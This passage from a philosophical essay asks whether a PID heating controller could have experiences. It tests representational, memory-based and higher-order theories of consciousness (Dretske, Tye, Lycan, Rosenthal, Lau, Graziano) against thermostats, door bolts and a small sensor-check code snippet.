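They also use "representation" differently from Bechtel, so although they agree with him about the governor, they aren't answering quite the same question. In their theory, an abstract object, such as the digit 1, represents a physical thing, such as a switch, while Bechtel asks whether one physical state stands for another.

One of their examples also bears on step 1. In an older car with no thermostat, the driver keeps turning the heater knob to stay comfortable. In their analysis, the driver is the controller. He compares the temperature with the one he wants and works out how far to turn the knob. The diagram of the system is the same as for a digital thermostat, except for what does the comparing and what kind of signal it sends. The driver also feels cold. Since the thermostat makes the same comparison, the comparison alone can't explain the feeling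 unless the thermostat feels cold too.

### Thermostats with beliefs

John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence research, went further than representation in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979), writing that even thermostats can be said to have beliefs. An ordinary thermostat can believe that the room is too cold, too hot, or all right. McCarthy added that it has no opinion about the weather or the battle of Waterloo, and doesn't believe that it believes anything. He thought it legitimate to ascribe a belief to a machine when doing so expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and most useful when we don't fully know how the machine works. We do know how thermostats work, so the ascription is easy to check in their case but we don't need it.

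John Searle replied in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) by asking what it would take to show that a thermostat, a piece of metal on the wall, had real beliefs that could be strong or weak, anxious or secure, dogmatic or rational. He thought that the study of the mind starts from the fact that people have beliefs and thermostats don't, and that any theory that implies otherwise is false.

Searle's reply has the same form as the argument about the oven. He assumes a verdict about thermostats and uses it against a theory. The verdict looks safer for belief than for experience, because we can list things that human beliefs do and a thermostat's states don't. A person who believes the room is cold can doubt it, infer from it that the window is open, or mention it to somebody. But McCarthy had already agreed that a thermostat does none of this. He and Searle disagree about whether, once we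 have described everything a system does, it is a further question whether its beliefs are real.

Daniel Dennett thought there is no sharp point at which real representation begins. On his view, a system has beliefs if we can reliably predict its behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and goals, which he called taking the intentional stance. A thermostat barely qualifies, because a simple mechanical description predicts its behaviour just as well. In "True Believers" (1981) he imagined improving a thermostat step by step, giving it more ways to detect the temperature and more ways to act on it. At first its control unit could work equally well in some quite different machine. As the improvements accumulate, the unit suits fewer other uses, and its states become more definitely about the room it regulates. Dennett later added that the patterns we see by taking the intentional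 stance are real features of the system, even though we need the stance to see them.

Dennett and McCarthy would therefore accept step 2, but in a sense that has nothing to do with feeling. Someone can predict a chess program's moves by what it "wants" to do with its queen without having to believe that the program has experiences.

Other philosophers would reject step 2. They hold that only conscious beings truly represent anything, so a thermostat, like a map, has at most the meaning that people give it or pretend it has. This view is often called the phenomenal intentionality thesis. One difficulty for it is that people seem to keep their beliefs in dreamless sleep. Its defenders can answer that a sleeping person's belief could become a conscious thought, but the same can't be said of a controller's stored values if the controller is never conscious.

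The thesis that only conscious beings represent does block the argument. But it can show that the controller represents nothing only if we already know that the controller isn't conscious, which is the point in dispute. The thesis also makes step 1, that anything that represents is conscious, true only because it requires consciousness for representation. Someone who proposed step 1 to explain experience in terms of representation can then no longer use it for that purpose.

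### Good regulators and their models

Conant and Ashby's Good Regulator Theorem appeared to show mathematically that a controller must represent what it controls. The title of their paper claims that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. They used "model" to mean, roughly, a simplified copy, in which the system's states map to the regulator's states so that the regulator behaves like a coarser version of the system.

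Their proof shows that the simplest good regulators are models, which is less than the title claims. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) point out in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* that it doesn't cover regulators that are "unnecessarily complex". Suppose a room has two identical heaters and the regulator picks one at random each time. It may keep the temperature perfect, but there is no such mapping, because the room's state doesn't determine which heater the regulator uses.

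The internal model principle, a related result in control engineering, needs stronger assumptions. In its simplest case, a controller that removes the effect of any constant disturbance must contain an integrator, which in a PID controller is the running sum of the error. The sum is a "model" in the thin sense that it stays constant when the error is zero, just as the disturbance stays constant. But researchers in artificial life have built many agents that do their tasks with no apparent model.

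Virgo and colleagues repair the theorem by redefining "model". Under their definition, a regulator has a model if an observer can consistently interpret its states as beliefs about its environment that it updates as it receives readings. They prove that every good regulator has a model in this sense.

The model consists of an agent, whose possible states form a set X, and an environment, whose possible states form a set Y. It is deterministic and runs in discrete steps. At each step, the agent's state x determines its action, the environment changes and produces a sensor reading, and x and the reading together determine the agent's next state.

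An observer then chooses a good set G, which contains every combination (x, y) that counts as success. For a thermostat, this might be every combination in which the room is between 19 °C and 25 °C. The agent is a good regulator if there is a non-empty regulating set R that lies inside G and is closed, meaning that if the present combination is in R, the next one is too. Once the system is in R, therefore, it stays in G for ever.

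The beliefs come straight from R:

ψ(x) = {y : (x, y) ∈ R}

For each state x of the agent, ψ(x) is the set of environment states that can occur together with x inside R. The observer interprets an agent in state x as believing that the environment is in one of those states.

A small version of the thermostat with two switching temperatures shows how this works. Suppose the room warms by exactly 1 degree a minute with the heater on and cools by 1 degree with it off. The thermostat switches on when the reading drops to 18 °C and off when it rises to 22 °C, and the good set is 18 to 22 °C. The largest regulating set gives these beliefs:

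| State of the thermostat | Temperatures that can go with it in R |
|---|---|
| Heater on | 18, 19, 20, 21 |
| Heater off | 19, 20, 21, 22 |

The pair "on, 22" is not in R because the room would reach 23 °C a minute later. The pair "off, 18" is not in R because the room would fall below 18 °C. So when the heater is on, the observer interprets the thermostat as believing that the room is from 18 to 21 °C.

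The beliefs must also change sensibly. Suppose the heater is on and the next reading is 20 °C. A careful reasoner who knew how the room behaves and started out believing it was between 18 and 21 °C would conclude that it is now at exactly 20 °C. The thermostat stays in its "on" state, so its attributed belief is still 18 to 21 °C. Virgo and colleagues allow this and treat it as forgetting. The new belief may be vaguer than the evidence supports, but it must not rule out anything the evidence leaves open.

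Their central lemma is that the beliefs ψ(x) always update correctly in this sense if and only if R is closed. The proof is short and mostly consists of writing out the definitions. For any (x, y) in R, closure means that the next environment state is among those that R pairs with the agent's next state, which is the same as saying that the updated belief hasn't excluded the true state.

The goal is defined similarly, with φ(x) as the set of environment states that count as success when the agent is in state x. Since R lies inside G, ψ(x) always lies inside φ(x). The observer can therefore describe the agent as always believing that its goal is being met and correctly expecting its next action to keep it met.

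The same construction gives content to the PID controller's running sum. Suppose the weather never changes and R contains only the combinations in which the room has settled at 20 °C. With Ki at 1, a sum of 25 then occurs only when the room needs 25% power, so a controller with that sum can count as believing that the room needs 25% power. If the observer chooses a larger R that includes rooms still warming up, the same sum occurs with many different heating needs, and the belief becomes vaguer.

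Virgo and colleagues follow Dennett in deliberately making the interpretation depend on the observer. The observer decides where the agent ends and the environment begins, what the agent's goal is and which regulating set to use, so another observer could attribute different beliefs to the same device. But whether a given interpretation is consistent depends on how the device behaves, not on the observer's choice.

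An earlier paper, *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners* (Virgo, Biehl and McGregor, 2021), describes a machine whose stored number can have more than one meaning. The machine receives two kinds of input, such as heads and tails, and stores only the difference between the two counts. An observer can interpret it as working out which of two biased coins is producing the inputs. Suppose the two coins are equally likely at first. If one lands heads two times in three and the other one time in three, each head doubles the odds in favour of the first coin and each tail halves them, so a stored difference of 2 means odds of 4 to 1. If the coins instead land heads three times in four and one time in four, the same stored 2 means odds of 9 to 1, and nothing inside the machine gives a reason to prefer either pair of coins.

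The running sum in a PID controller is also a net total, in which errors above and below the set-point cancel. One could similarly interpret it as the weight of evidence that the room tends to be too cold rather than too warm. This interpretation is consistent with the arithmetic, although no engineer would describe the sum that way.

### Doorstops, detectives and bolts

The theorem covers every good regulator, and Virgo and colleagues apply it to a doorstop, whose job is to hold a door open. A doorstop has only one state, so ψ assigns it a single, unchanging belief, that the world is in one of the states in R. The theorem permits this interpretation as readily as any other, but they call the interpretation trivial and don't recommend taking it seriously.

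Virgo and colleagues put a detective at the other extreme, who searches for clues, questions witnesses and eliminates suspects. The beliefs that the theorem attributes to the detective would change with each discovery and reflect what the detective really knows. They think the difference lies in how closely the agent's states are intertwined with its environment, but leave measuring it to future work. The small thermostat above is close to the doorstop, since its two beliefs differ only in whether they exclude 18 or 22 °C. Because its sum can distinguish many different heating needs, the PID controller is closer to the detective, though still far from it.

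If representing something takes this little, it can't suffice for experience unless doorstops are conscious. Step 1 also requires memory, which a doorstop lacks, but very simple objects can have memory too. A bolt that can slide across only when the door is shut has two states and stays where somebody last left it, so it remembers one bit. If the goal is that the door never stands open while bolted, the bolt is a good regulator. When it is across, ψ assigns it the belief that the door is shut, and when it is drawn back, the belief that the door is either open or shut. The bolt therefore represents something and remembers it, and its belief even depends on its state. On this reading of "represents", step 1 implies that door bolts have experiences.

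Defenders of step 1 therefore need a stricter meaning of "represents", and they have to use the same one in step 2. The argument would be invalid if "represents" depended on an observer's interpretation when showing that a controller represents the room, but meant having something like Searle's real beliefs when making it plausible that whatever represents has experiences.

Bechtel's standards are a reasonable middle course. They exclude the doorstop and the bolt, because people use those to hold doors, not to carry information to anything. They count the controller's error as a representation, and its running sum too if part of the sum's purpose is to track heat loss. Bechtel calls the governor's representations very low-level and contrasts them with the concepts and symbols that people reason with. He claims only that such states help explain how a system coordinates its behaviour with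 its surroundings. By these standards step 2 is true, at least of the error, so anyone who denies that the oven is conscious has to reject step 1.

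## Representational theories of experience and the conditions they add

Representational theories of experience are the published views closest to step 1. They identify what an experience is like with what it represents. When someone sees a pumpkin, for example, the experience represents something orange, round and a few feet away. On these theories, a complete description of what the experience represents would include everything about how the pumpkin looks.

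Fred Dretske, Michael Tye and William Lycan, three of the main defenders of these theories, each add a condition that a representation must meet to count as an experience. So something can represent without having experiences. Dretske takes instruments such as thermometers and speedometers as his model of representation, but on his theory they have no experiences. On each theory, the PID controller has experiences only if its representations meet the added condition.

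### The transparency of experience

The main motive for these theories is that introspection seems to reveal only what an experience represents. G. E. Moore observed in 1903 that when we try to examine the sensation of blue, we find only the blue, and the rest of the sensation is "as if it were diaphanous". Philosophers call this the transparency of experience. Skokowski, in *Review of Naturalizing the Mind*, reports Dretske's example of a person describing the taste of a wine, who has nothing to attend to except the wine.

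Moore was less sure about this than many who cite him. *Insects and the Problem of Simple Minds* (2008) quotes his next sentence, where he adds that we can make out the rest of the sensation if we look attentively and know there is something to look for. Transparency is therefore evidence for representational theories but not proof, because people might overlook features of their experiences.

Dretske gives further reasons in *Experience as Representation*. Someone can hallucinate a pink rat when nothing in the room or the brain is pink or rat-shaped. This is puzzling if experiencing pink requires a pink thing, but not if it only requires representing one, since a broken speedometer can show 100 mph when nothing is moving at that speed. The representational view also explains why a surgeon who looks into the brain of somebody seeing a pumpkin finds nothing orange there. The surgeon sees the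 representation without seeing what it represents, like a person looking at a book in a language they can't read.

Kent Bach objects that when people take off their glasses, things look different but don't seem to have become fuzzy, so the blur appears to belong to the experience. Dretske replies that nothing in the head becomes blurry either, and that the experience represents the things as blurry. That doesn't quite answer Bach, who denies that the things look fuzzy. A better answer might be that blurred vision represents less, since it leaves out the exact location of edges.

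Ned Block objects that hearing something overhead differs from seeing something overhead, although both experiences represent the same location. Dretske answers that the experiences also represent other things, such as loudness, and perhaps even which sense is supplying the information, though he admits this last idea may be far-fetched. If defenders can always find one more thing that an experience represents, their theory is hard to test.

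Even if the theory is right about all these cases, it explains only what makes one experience different from another. Every difference between experiences could be a difference in what they represent, even if many representations involve no experience at all. Similarly, two showings of a film differ only if the recordings differ, but a recording can exist without being played.

### Dretske's natural functions

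On Dretske's theory, a state represents a property if it has the function of indicating that property. The state is an experience only if that function is natural and the state supplies information that the system could learn to use.

A thermometer's function is conventional because it depends on how people use the device, but nobody assigned meanings to events in the brain. Dretske thinks evolution gave sensory states their functions and learning gives beliefs theirs.

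Dretske explains the learning condition with a speedometer that has no markings. The needle's position already varies with the car's speed, but nobody can use it until someone adds the numbers. Learning does something similar for experience. A child who has never seen a tree has the same visual experience as an adult looking from the same angle, but only the adult has learned to believe that it is a tree. Dretske counts an inherited representation as an experience only if learning could turn it into a belief in this way. Skokowski takes an example that fails this condition from David Marr's theory of vision. In Marr's theory, early visual processing detects "zero-crossings", which mark abrupt changes in brightness. People can't learn to form beliefs from these, and they don't experience them.

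The function of the controller's error is conventional too, since it comes from the engineers who fitted the sensor. The controller also can't learn. Dretske's theory therefore excludes the oven for two separate reasons.

Neither reason alone would exclude every simple controller. Animals' bodies regulate blood sugar much as a thermostat regulates a room, using internal states that evolved to do so. *Insects and the Problem of Simple Minds* mentions these states as examples of representations that are presumably not conscious. If that is right, having an evolved function isn't enough to make a state an experience, and only the learning condition could exclude a controller that had evolved.

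But the learning condition may be easy to meet. *Insects and the Problem of Simple Minds* interprets Dretske as requiring, at a minimum, simple learning that associates one inherited representation with another. Some household thermostats record when their owners turn up the heating, then begin turning it up automatically at those times. They associate the time of day with a temperature, and if that is enough learning, they fail Dretske's test only because engineers assigned the functions of their states.

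A controller might also pass both tests. Suppose engineers start with thousands of random circuits, copy the ones that keep a room's temperature steadiest, make small random changes to the copies, and repeat this for many generations. Nobody decides what any state inside the winning circuit should indicate. The engineers do choose what counts as success, and one could object that this makes the functions conventional. But people also choose which bloodhounds to breed, and nobody thinks this makes the function of a bloodhound's sense of smell conventional. The comparison is imperfect because dogs could smell before people bred them. Still, if the winning circuit could learn, it is unclear what in Dretske's theory would exclude it, however simple it was.

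The emphasis on history also excludes a being that most people would want to count as conscious. In a thought experiment by the philosopher Donald Davidson, lightning strikes a swamp and happens to assemble an exact physical copy of a man. This "Swampman" walks, talks and cries out when he is hurt. But he has no ancestors and has never learned anything, so none of his states has a function, and on Dretske's theory he therefore feels nothing.

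Dretske accepts that physically identical creatures with different histories could have different experiences. He compares them to two identical photographs, which can be pictures of different people if they are twins. The comparison shows the idea is coherent, but it's still hard to believe that a man screaming with a burnt hand feels nothing because of how he came to exist. *Swampman, Etiology, and Content* reports another reply, that theories like Dretske's are about how representation works in the actual world, so they don't have to fit our intuitions about imaginary cases. Anyone who gives this reply should be equally cautious about using intuitions about thermostats to support the theory.

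Dretske's theory also implies that if a controller did have an experience, it would be easy to say what the experience was like. Dretske argues that a person who knows exactly what kind of electric field a dogfish is sensing knows everything about the quality of that experience. By the same reasoning, the quality of the oven's experience would be the property it represents, such as being 3 degrees below the set-point.

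### Tye's PANIC theory

Tye's condition concerns what a representation is ready to do, not how it came to exist. In a 1995 passage reprinted in Frankish's *Consciousness*, Tye identifies what an experience is like with its "Poised Abstract Nonconceptual Intentional Content", or PANIC.

"Intentional" here means that the state represents something. The controller's error meets this requirement on Bechtel's standards.

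"Nonconceptual" means the system doesn't need a concept of each feature its experience represents. Tye points out that people can distinguish perhaps ten million colours, while a colour dictionary from 1950 had 4,000 names for its 7,056 samples. Someone can see the difference between two very similar reds without a separate concept of either. The controller has no concepts, so whatever it represents is nonconceptual.

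"Abstract" means that the content involves general features, not particular objects. For example, pain that seems to be in an amputated leg can feel just as it would if the leg were still there. The controller meets this requirement too, because an error of 3 is the same state in any room and nothing in the controller identifies the room.

The remaining requirement, "poised", is harder to meet. The content must belong to the output of a sensory system and be ready to directly affect beliefs and desires, though it may not affect them if the person isn't paying attention. Tye also describes these sensory outputs as fundamentally maplike. A single temperature reading isn't, but engineers could fix that by installing a grid of sensors. The more serious problem is that the controller seems to have no beliefs or desires.

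John McCarthy was willing to say that a thermostat believes the room is too cold. If we accept that, we could also call the set-point a desire. The sensor's reading of 17 °C would then directly produce a belief that the room is 3 degrees too cold, and the thermostat would arguably meet all four of Tye's requirements. To exclude the thermostat, Tye has to say what real beliefs involve.

According to *Insects and the Problem of Simple Minds*, Tye argued in 2000 that honeybees are conscious but that caterpillars, plants and single-celled paramecia are not. A caterpillar's few behaviours are all automatic responses to stimuli, whereas bees learn facts about their surroundings and use them. Bees can learn which colours and shapes lead to a reward, find their way by landmarks, and apparently anticipate where an experimenter will move a feeding tray. For Tye, a change in behaviour involves belief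 only if the animal has an inner representation whose content explains the change. Injury and basic conditioning can change behaviour without involving belief.

The PID controller's response to a given temperature also depends on its stored values, so it isn't quite like Tye's caterpillar. If the running sum represents heat loss, that content helps explain how much heat the room gets. Following one fixed rule doesn't by itself show that the controller has no beliefs, because a bee might also always do the same thing given the same inputs and internal state. The clearer difference is that a bee can learn new responses to new kinds of things, while the controller can only vary the amount of heat according to its rule.

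Blindsight lets us test Tye's condition without relying on intuitions about thermostats. People with blindsight have damage to the part of the brain that first processes vision, and they say they see nothing in the affected part of their visual field. Yet Schubert describes how such a person may put a card through a tilted slot or correctly "guess" whether stripes are vertical or horizontal.

*Insects and the Problem of Simple Minds* uses blindsight to argue that bees aren't conscious. Simple animals process information much as people with blindsight do. If this processing doesn't produce beliefs, bees have none, and Tye's theory implies that they aren't conscious. If it does produce beliefs, people with blindsight probably have them too, although they have no visual experience, so Tye's condition is too weak.

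The same argument works better against the controller, which does far less than a bee or a person with blindsight. If we define belief loosely enough to include the controller, Tye's theory will wrongly imply that blindsight involves visual experience. This gives Tye a reason to define belief more strictly even if he has no opinion about thermostats. The argument assumes that people with blindsight are right that they see nothing, but some might have faint visual experiences that they wouldn't describe as seeing.

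Tye has since changed his mind about what consciousness is. Closer To Truth's *Tye's Irreducible Consciousness* reports that he now thinks consciousness has no borderline cases, whereas every plausible physical or functional condition for it does. He concludes that an irreducible form of consciousness exists in the basic constituents of nature. In his view, a complex state becomes an experience only if it enters a global workspace, which makes information available to many parts of a system, and what the experience is like still depends on what it represents. So although Tye now links even the tiniest parts of an oven to consciousness, his theory still implies that the controller does not experience the temperature, because it has no such workspace.

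### Lycan's inner monitoring

Lycan agrees with Dretske and Tye that the qualities of experience are properties that we represent things as having. For example, a visual state has a green quale if it represents physical greenness in the visual field. But Lycan thinks a state can have such a quality without being conscious. It becomes conscious when the system monitors it, through something like attention directed inwards. A driver who is thinking about something else may stop at a red light and then have no idea that he saw it. On Lycan's view, his brain represented the light, but he wasn't conscious of seeing it because he wasn't monitoring that state.

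The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Theories of Consciousness* puts Lycan in a different group from Dretske and Tye. Dretske and Tye hold that a state is conscious if it is ready to influence decisions, while Lycan also requires the system to represent the state itself.

The basic PID controller represents the room but has no state that represents its own representations, so it fails Lycan's test. Such a state is easy to add, however. Many industrial controllers raise an alarm if a sensor reading is impossible, which can happen when a wire breaks. The alarm represents one of the controller's own states as faulty, so the controller passes if that counts as monitoring. Lycan's comparison with attention suggests a stricter test, in which the monitor must be able to select among many states and make the selected one available to the rest of the system. An alarm that checks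 only one number would fail this test.

Dretske rejects the monitoring requirement. He argues that children don't understand that they represent things until they are three or four, yet two-year-olds are obviously conscious. This objection works better against theories that require thoughts about one's own mind than against Lycan's, because a two-year-old might be able to attend to an experience without understanding what an experience is. Dretske also imagines a viewer who briefly sees seven cards, then eight, and believes both times that there were seven. He thinks the two experiences differ even though the viewer doesn't realise it. Lycan could reply that inner attention registers details that the viewer forms no beliefs about.

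### Skokowski's physical detectors

In *Sensing Qualia*, Skokowski (2022) argues that we should look for qualia outside the brain. He calls his theory grounded functionalism. Like other functionalists, he identifies a mental state by its causes and effects, but he adds that the quale is a property of the thing that causes the sensation. His example is Julie, who dips a finger into 160 °F coffee. Nerve cells respond to the temperature and activate cells in her brain, but nothing in her brain is at 160 °F. According to Skokowski, the quale she experiences is the temperature of the coffee, and her senses detect it because natural selection gave them that function.

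An oven's sensor also responds to a temperature outside itself and passes the information on. The most obvious difference is that people gave the sensor its function. Skokowski makes this difference seem small in discussing a device that measures an electron's spin, a basic physical property. He writes that "we might say suggestively" that the device experiences the spin. He also imagines a bumblebee knocking the device's pointer to "Up" when there is no electron, and compares this to dreaming. He intends these as analogies, but then he needs to explain why they are only that. If the answer is that the device didn't evolve, his theory has the same trouble with Swampman as Dretske's does.

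Skokowski's view also has trouble with experiences that match nothing in the outside world. He mentions seeing a yellowish-orange afterimage and hearing a bell after bumping one's head, and he reasonably calls these misrepresentations. But the afterimage still looks orange when there is nothing orange for the quale to belong to. Dretske can say that the experience represents a colour that nothing nearby has, but this is harder for Skokowski because he locates the quale in the thing that causes the experience.

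He suggests that dreams may be more like beliefs than sensations and may lack the vivid qualities of real perception. He predicts that brain activity while dreaming of or imagining a colour will differ significantly from activity while seeing it. But most theories predict some difference, if only because a dreamer's eyes are closed, so finding one wouldn't be strong evidence for his theory.

Temperature provides another counterexample. If someone puts one hand in cold water and the other in hot water, and then puts both in lukewarm water, the lukewarm water feels warm to the first hand and cool to the second. The water has only one temperature, so its temperature can't be all that the person feels. Skokowski could reply that skin detects how the water's temperature compares with its own. The quale would then be a difference between two temperatures, like the controller's error.

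### Which kind of memory?

Step 1 also requires the system to remember what it represents, but "memory" can mean several things.

| Kind of memory | What it keeps | In a PID controller? |
|---|---|---|
| Running total | One value that combines past inputs | Yes, the accumulated error |
| Buffer | The latest input or inputs, until new ones replace them | Yes, the last error |
| Working memory | A few items ready for use in whatever the system is doing | No |
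| Recall of episodes | Particular past events | No |

Dretske, Tye and Lycan don't require a running total. It is hard to see why anyone would, because running totals are common and don't seem related to experience. A suntan, for example, is a rough running total of recent sun exposure.

A buffer is a more plausible requirement. A person must retain the last few notes to hear a melody, and something about an object's earlier position to see it move. The PID controller similarly retains its last error, so it already has one of the kinds of memory that experience is most likely to need. That doesn't show that it is conscious, because a buffer could be necessary for some experiences without being sufficient for any.

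Tye thinks that long-term memory matters more for belief than for experience. To believe that an animal is a horse, a person needs a stored representation of horses to apply to what they see. But a person can experience a precise shade of red without a stored representation of that shade. Amnesia also suggests that experience doesn't require remembering past events, since people with severe amnesia may not remember what happened ten minutes ago but still see colours and feel pain.

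Some recent theories give memory a central role. Lacalli, in *The function(s) of consciousness* (2024), argues that consciousness first evolved to let an animal's past experiences influence its motivations. For example, an animal might hold back from eating something because it remembers being hurt in a similar situation. Learning from experience lets an animal change its behaviour immediately, whereas evolution takes generations to change a reflex.

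Lacalli argues that to have agency, by which he means the ability to change a pre-programmed sequence of actions, an animal must be able to store memories and recall them. In his view, simple conditioning is not enough, because it only adjusts behaviour within limits that evolution has already set. He finds support in Ginsburg and Jablonka's theory, in which associative learning is central to how animals gain voluntary control over their motivations. He concludes that any complete account of how consciousness evolved must be partly a theory of memory.

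The PID controller can't recall past events, so it lacks the kind of memory that Lacalli describes. But his theory wouldn't support step 1 even if the controller had that memory. He distinguishes why consciousness evolved from what happens when an animal has a sensation. Memory may explain why consciousness was useful, but he thinks the brain probably doesn't have to access memory each time it produces a sensation. He also offers his account as a hypothesis about the distant past, where there is little direct evidence. And he doesn't claim that storing and recalling information is enough for experience. If it were, an ordinary database would be a candidate for consciousness.

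### Schubert's sensory mimics

Working memory is the most promising kind of memory for a defender of step 1. Schubert notes that the neuroscientist Bernard Baars identifies the contents of working memory with the contents of consciousness. But Schubert argues that working memory can hold information about sounds, sights or injuries without any corresponding qualia.

He imagines Bob, who has become completely deaf and wears glasses that display descriptions of the sounds around him. Bob reads people's words as they speak, and when a motorbike passes, he reads the description and remarks on how noisy it is. He responds much as a hearing person would, but he has no auditory experience. Alice is blind and wears glasses that play spoken descriptions of her surroundings. Charlene can't feel pain, so she wears a suit that detects injuries and reports their severity and location through earbuds.

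Schubert points out that Bob and his glasses together receive the same sounds as a hearing person, and that we can suppose Bob ends up with much the same facts. Bob still wouldn't hear anything if surgeons implanted the equipment in his brain and it displayed the words to his retinas, so the reason he can't hear isn't that the processing happens outside his head. Schubert's explanation is that Bob's working memory contains descriptions of sounds but not the detailed sound patterns they came from. Schubert thinks the two are closely connected in normal perception. A person who recognises a mug also sees its colour and brightness at every visible point, and can look more closely at any part of it.

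Bob sees the words on his glasses, so he has experiences and isn't a counterexample to step 1. He lacks auditory experience, so his case shows only that representing sounds in working memory doesn't guarantee hearing them. Schubert extends the idea to robots that use only symbolic descriptions from all their senses, and he thinks they could behave intelligently without qualia. Such a robot would be a counterexample if it had no experience, but Bob's case can't establish that it has none, because Bob can tell us what he doesn't hear and we have no similar way to check the robot.

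Schubert's example of Bob doesn't refute Tye or Dretske either. Tye would say that Bob has beliefs about sounds, and that beliefs have no felt qualities. Dretske would also classify what Bob knows about the motorbike as belief, not auditory experience. The example is a problem only for someone who thinks that any representation of a sound in working memory is an experience of that sound.

In Schubert's theory, the controller's simplicity matters less than one might expect. He describes each kind of sensation as a set of locations with one or more values at each. Vision needs a huge number of locations, with several values for colour and brightness, but he suggests that a headache might need only six locations in the head, each with a single value for how much it hurts. A heating system with six temperature sensors has just as much structure, but it lacks a working memory in which descriptions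 such as "too hot on the left" stay connected to the readings behind them. An engineer could add a simple version of this, but Schubert doesn't claim that such a connection would be enough. He says that building it into a robot would allow for the possibility of feelings, but that we still couldn't confidently predict them.

### What remains of step 1

A defender of step 1 could make the memory requirement stricter and say that a system has experiences if it represents things and keeps those representations in a working memory that it can use for several purposes. This would exclude the PID controller, which uses its stored values only to set the heat. But it would seem to include a navigation app, which stores a car's position, destination and route, and uses them to draw a map, give directions and predict the arrival time. Most people are no more inclined to think that the app has experiences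 than that the oven does, so the same argument could be repeated with the app.

The alternative is to give up the claim that representation and memory are sufficient for consciousness. They could still be necessary, since it is hard to imagine hearing a melody without representing the notes and briefly retaining them. The central idea of representational theories could also still be true, because it concerns what experiences are like, not which systems have them. On that view, an error of 3 would determine what the oven's experience was like if it had one, but not whether it had one.

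## Theories that require self-monitoring or broadcast

The basic PID controller stores nothing about itself and uses its stored values only to set the heat. According to higher-order theories, experience requires a system to represent its own mental states. According to global workspace theories, it requires a system to make a content available to many different processes at once. Someone who wants to repair step 1 could add either condition to representation and memory, but engineers can meet simple versions of both very easily.

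### Three ways to monitor a mind

Lycan's theory, in which monitoring works like attention directed inwards, is one of several higher-order theories. The philosopher David Rosenthal proposed instead that a mental state is conscious when the person has a thought about being in it. When someone consciously sees a red light, the brain represents the light, and the person also has a thought like "I am seeing red". This higher-order thought is usually not conscious itself, and it must seem to the person to arise without inference. Someone who infers from a therapist's remarks that they are angry has a thought about their anger, but the anger may still be unconscious.

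The neuroscientist Hakwan Lau's theory, perceptual reality monitoring, starts from the brain's need to tell whether activity in its sensory areas comes from the world, from imagination or from random noise. The philosopher Schwitzgebel (2026) explains in *AI and Consciousness* that, on this theory, a sensory representation becomes conscious when a mechanism classifies it as something other than noise and makes it available to later processing. The representation doesn't have to reach every part of the mind, but it must suitably affect a "narrative system capable of causal reasoning".

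Attention is the process that gives some signals more of the brain's resources than others. The neuroscientist Michael Graziano's attention schema theory holds that the brain uses a simplified model of attention to help control it. The model leaves out the neurons and represents attention as a sort of inner grasp of things. According to the theory, when people say they are aware of an apple, they are reporting what this model contains.

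Graziano supports the theory with a principle from control engineering, citing Conant and Ashby, that a controller benefits from a model of what it controls. But a thermostat with a PID controller can hold a room at 20 °C without any component that calculates how the room will respond to heat. A model would help if the thermostat had to prepare for a crowded party. Controlling attention may require similar prediction, but the general principle doesn't establish that it does.

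### A controller that checks its sensor

Suppose the oven's temperature sensor is precise enough that its last digit wavers even when the temperature is steady. Ten identical readings in a row then suggest that the sensor has frozen. An engineer could add these lines to the PID program:

```
if reading == last_reading:
    same = same + 1
else:
    same = 1
suspect = (same >= 10)
last_reading = reading
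```

When `suspect` is true, the controller stops updating its running sum and switches the heater off.

By Bechtel's standards, this flag is a representation. It carries information about whether the sensor is working, the engineer added it for that purpose, and the program uses it. It can also be wrong, because a healthy sensor will occasionally give the same reading ten times by chance. The controller now stores a value about part of itself. Does that make any of its states conscious?

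On Rosenthal's theory, the natural answer is that a flag isn't a thought. A thought such as "I am seeing red" uses a concept of seeing and a concept of oneself, and the controller has neither. But the more sophisticated these concepts have to be, the more likely the theory is to imply that babies and dogs have no experience. Rosenthal replies that the concepts can be very simple, perhaps no more than a way to distinguish oneself from everything else. Simple concepts are easier to build. For example, each of forty heating controllers in an office block might send a central computer a message such as "controller 12: sensor suspect", in which the number distinguishes that controller from the other thirty-nine.

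A defender could say that this number isn't a concept because the controller can't do anything else with it. Someone with a concept of seeing can apply it to other people, think that they saw something yesterday, or doubt that they are seeing anything now. This is a reasonable way to exclude the controller, but it's unclear how many animals would pass this test.

Lau's theory fits the flag better, since the flag separates good sensory information from bad. But on his theory, the conscious states would be the ones that pass the check, so if the oven had experiences, it would have them during normal operation and lose them when the flag came on. The best reason to exclude the oven is that it has no narrative system and can't reason about causes. The reality-monitoring check requires neither, so it doesn't exclude the oven on its own.

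Lau doesn't think a conscious machine would be very hard to build. According to Schwitzgebel, Lau suggests a robot with cameras that could judge how similar its representations are to one another and how likely they are to be mistaken under various conditions. The oven can check whether two readings are the same, but it can't judge how similar they are.

The flag doesn't meet Graziano's requirement because it doesn't model attention, and a controller with one sensor has no attention to model. An engineer could add a second sensor and have the program use whichever seems more reliable, which would be a crude form of selection. If the program also stored which sensor it was using and a prediction of how long it would keep using it, the controller would have a tiny model of its own selection process. It still wouldn't represent that process as awareness, and Graziano's theory is meant to explain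 why people believe and say they are aware. A defender of the theory can exclude the oven because nothing in it represents the oven as having experiences.

Any machine that can read its own memory arguably represents its own processing, so if self-representation were enough for consciousness, most computers would be conscious. Schwitzgebel calls this kind of difficulty the Problem of Minimal Instantiation. A higher-order theorist can reply that this is the wrong kind of self-representation, that it represents the wrong kind of state, or that consciousness requires something more. Otherwise, the theorist has to accept that consciousness is common.

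Evidence from people suggests that simple monitoring isn't enough for consciousness, so the theorist doesn't have to rely on intuitions about ovens. Schwitzgebel points out that speakers keep track of what their listeners know, including what they know about the speaker's aims. Students constantly judge what they have and haven't learned, and people adjust their movements when part of a plan starts to go wrong. Probably not every state monitored in these ways becomes conscious. If much human monitoring happens without experience, a higher-order theory needs a stricter condition anyway, which would probably exclude the flag.

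The psychologist Axel Cleeremans has proposed a much stricter theory, on which a system becomes conscious by learning to redescribe its own inner workings so that it can better predict the results of its actions, especially among other agents like itself. No oven does this, and Schwitzgebel notes that very few animals seem to do it either, so the theory risks the chauvinism that Block warned about.

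### The problem of the rock

Alvin Goldman objected to higher-order theories by pointing out that thinking about a rock doesn't make the rock conscious. He asked why merely having a thought about a mental state should make that state conscious.

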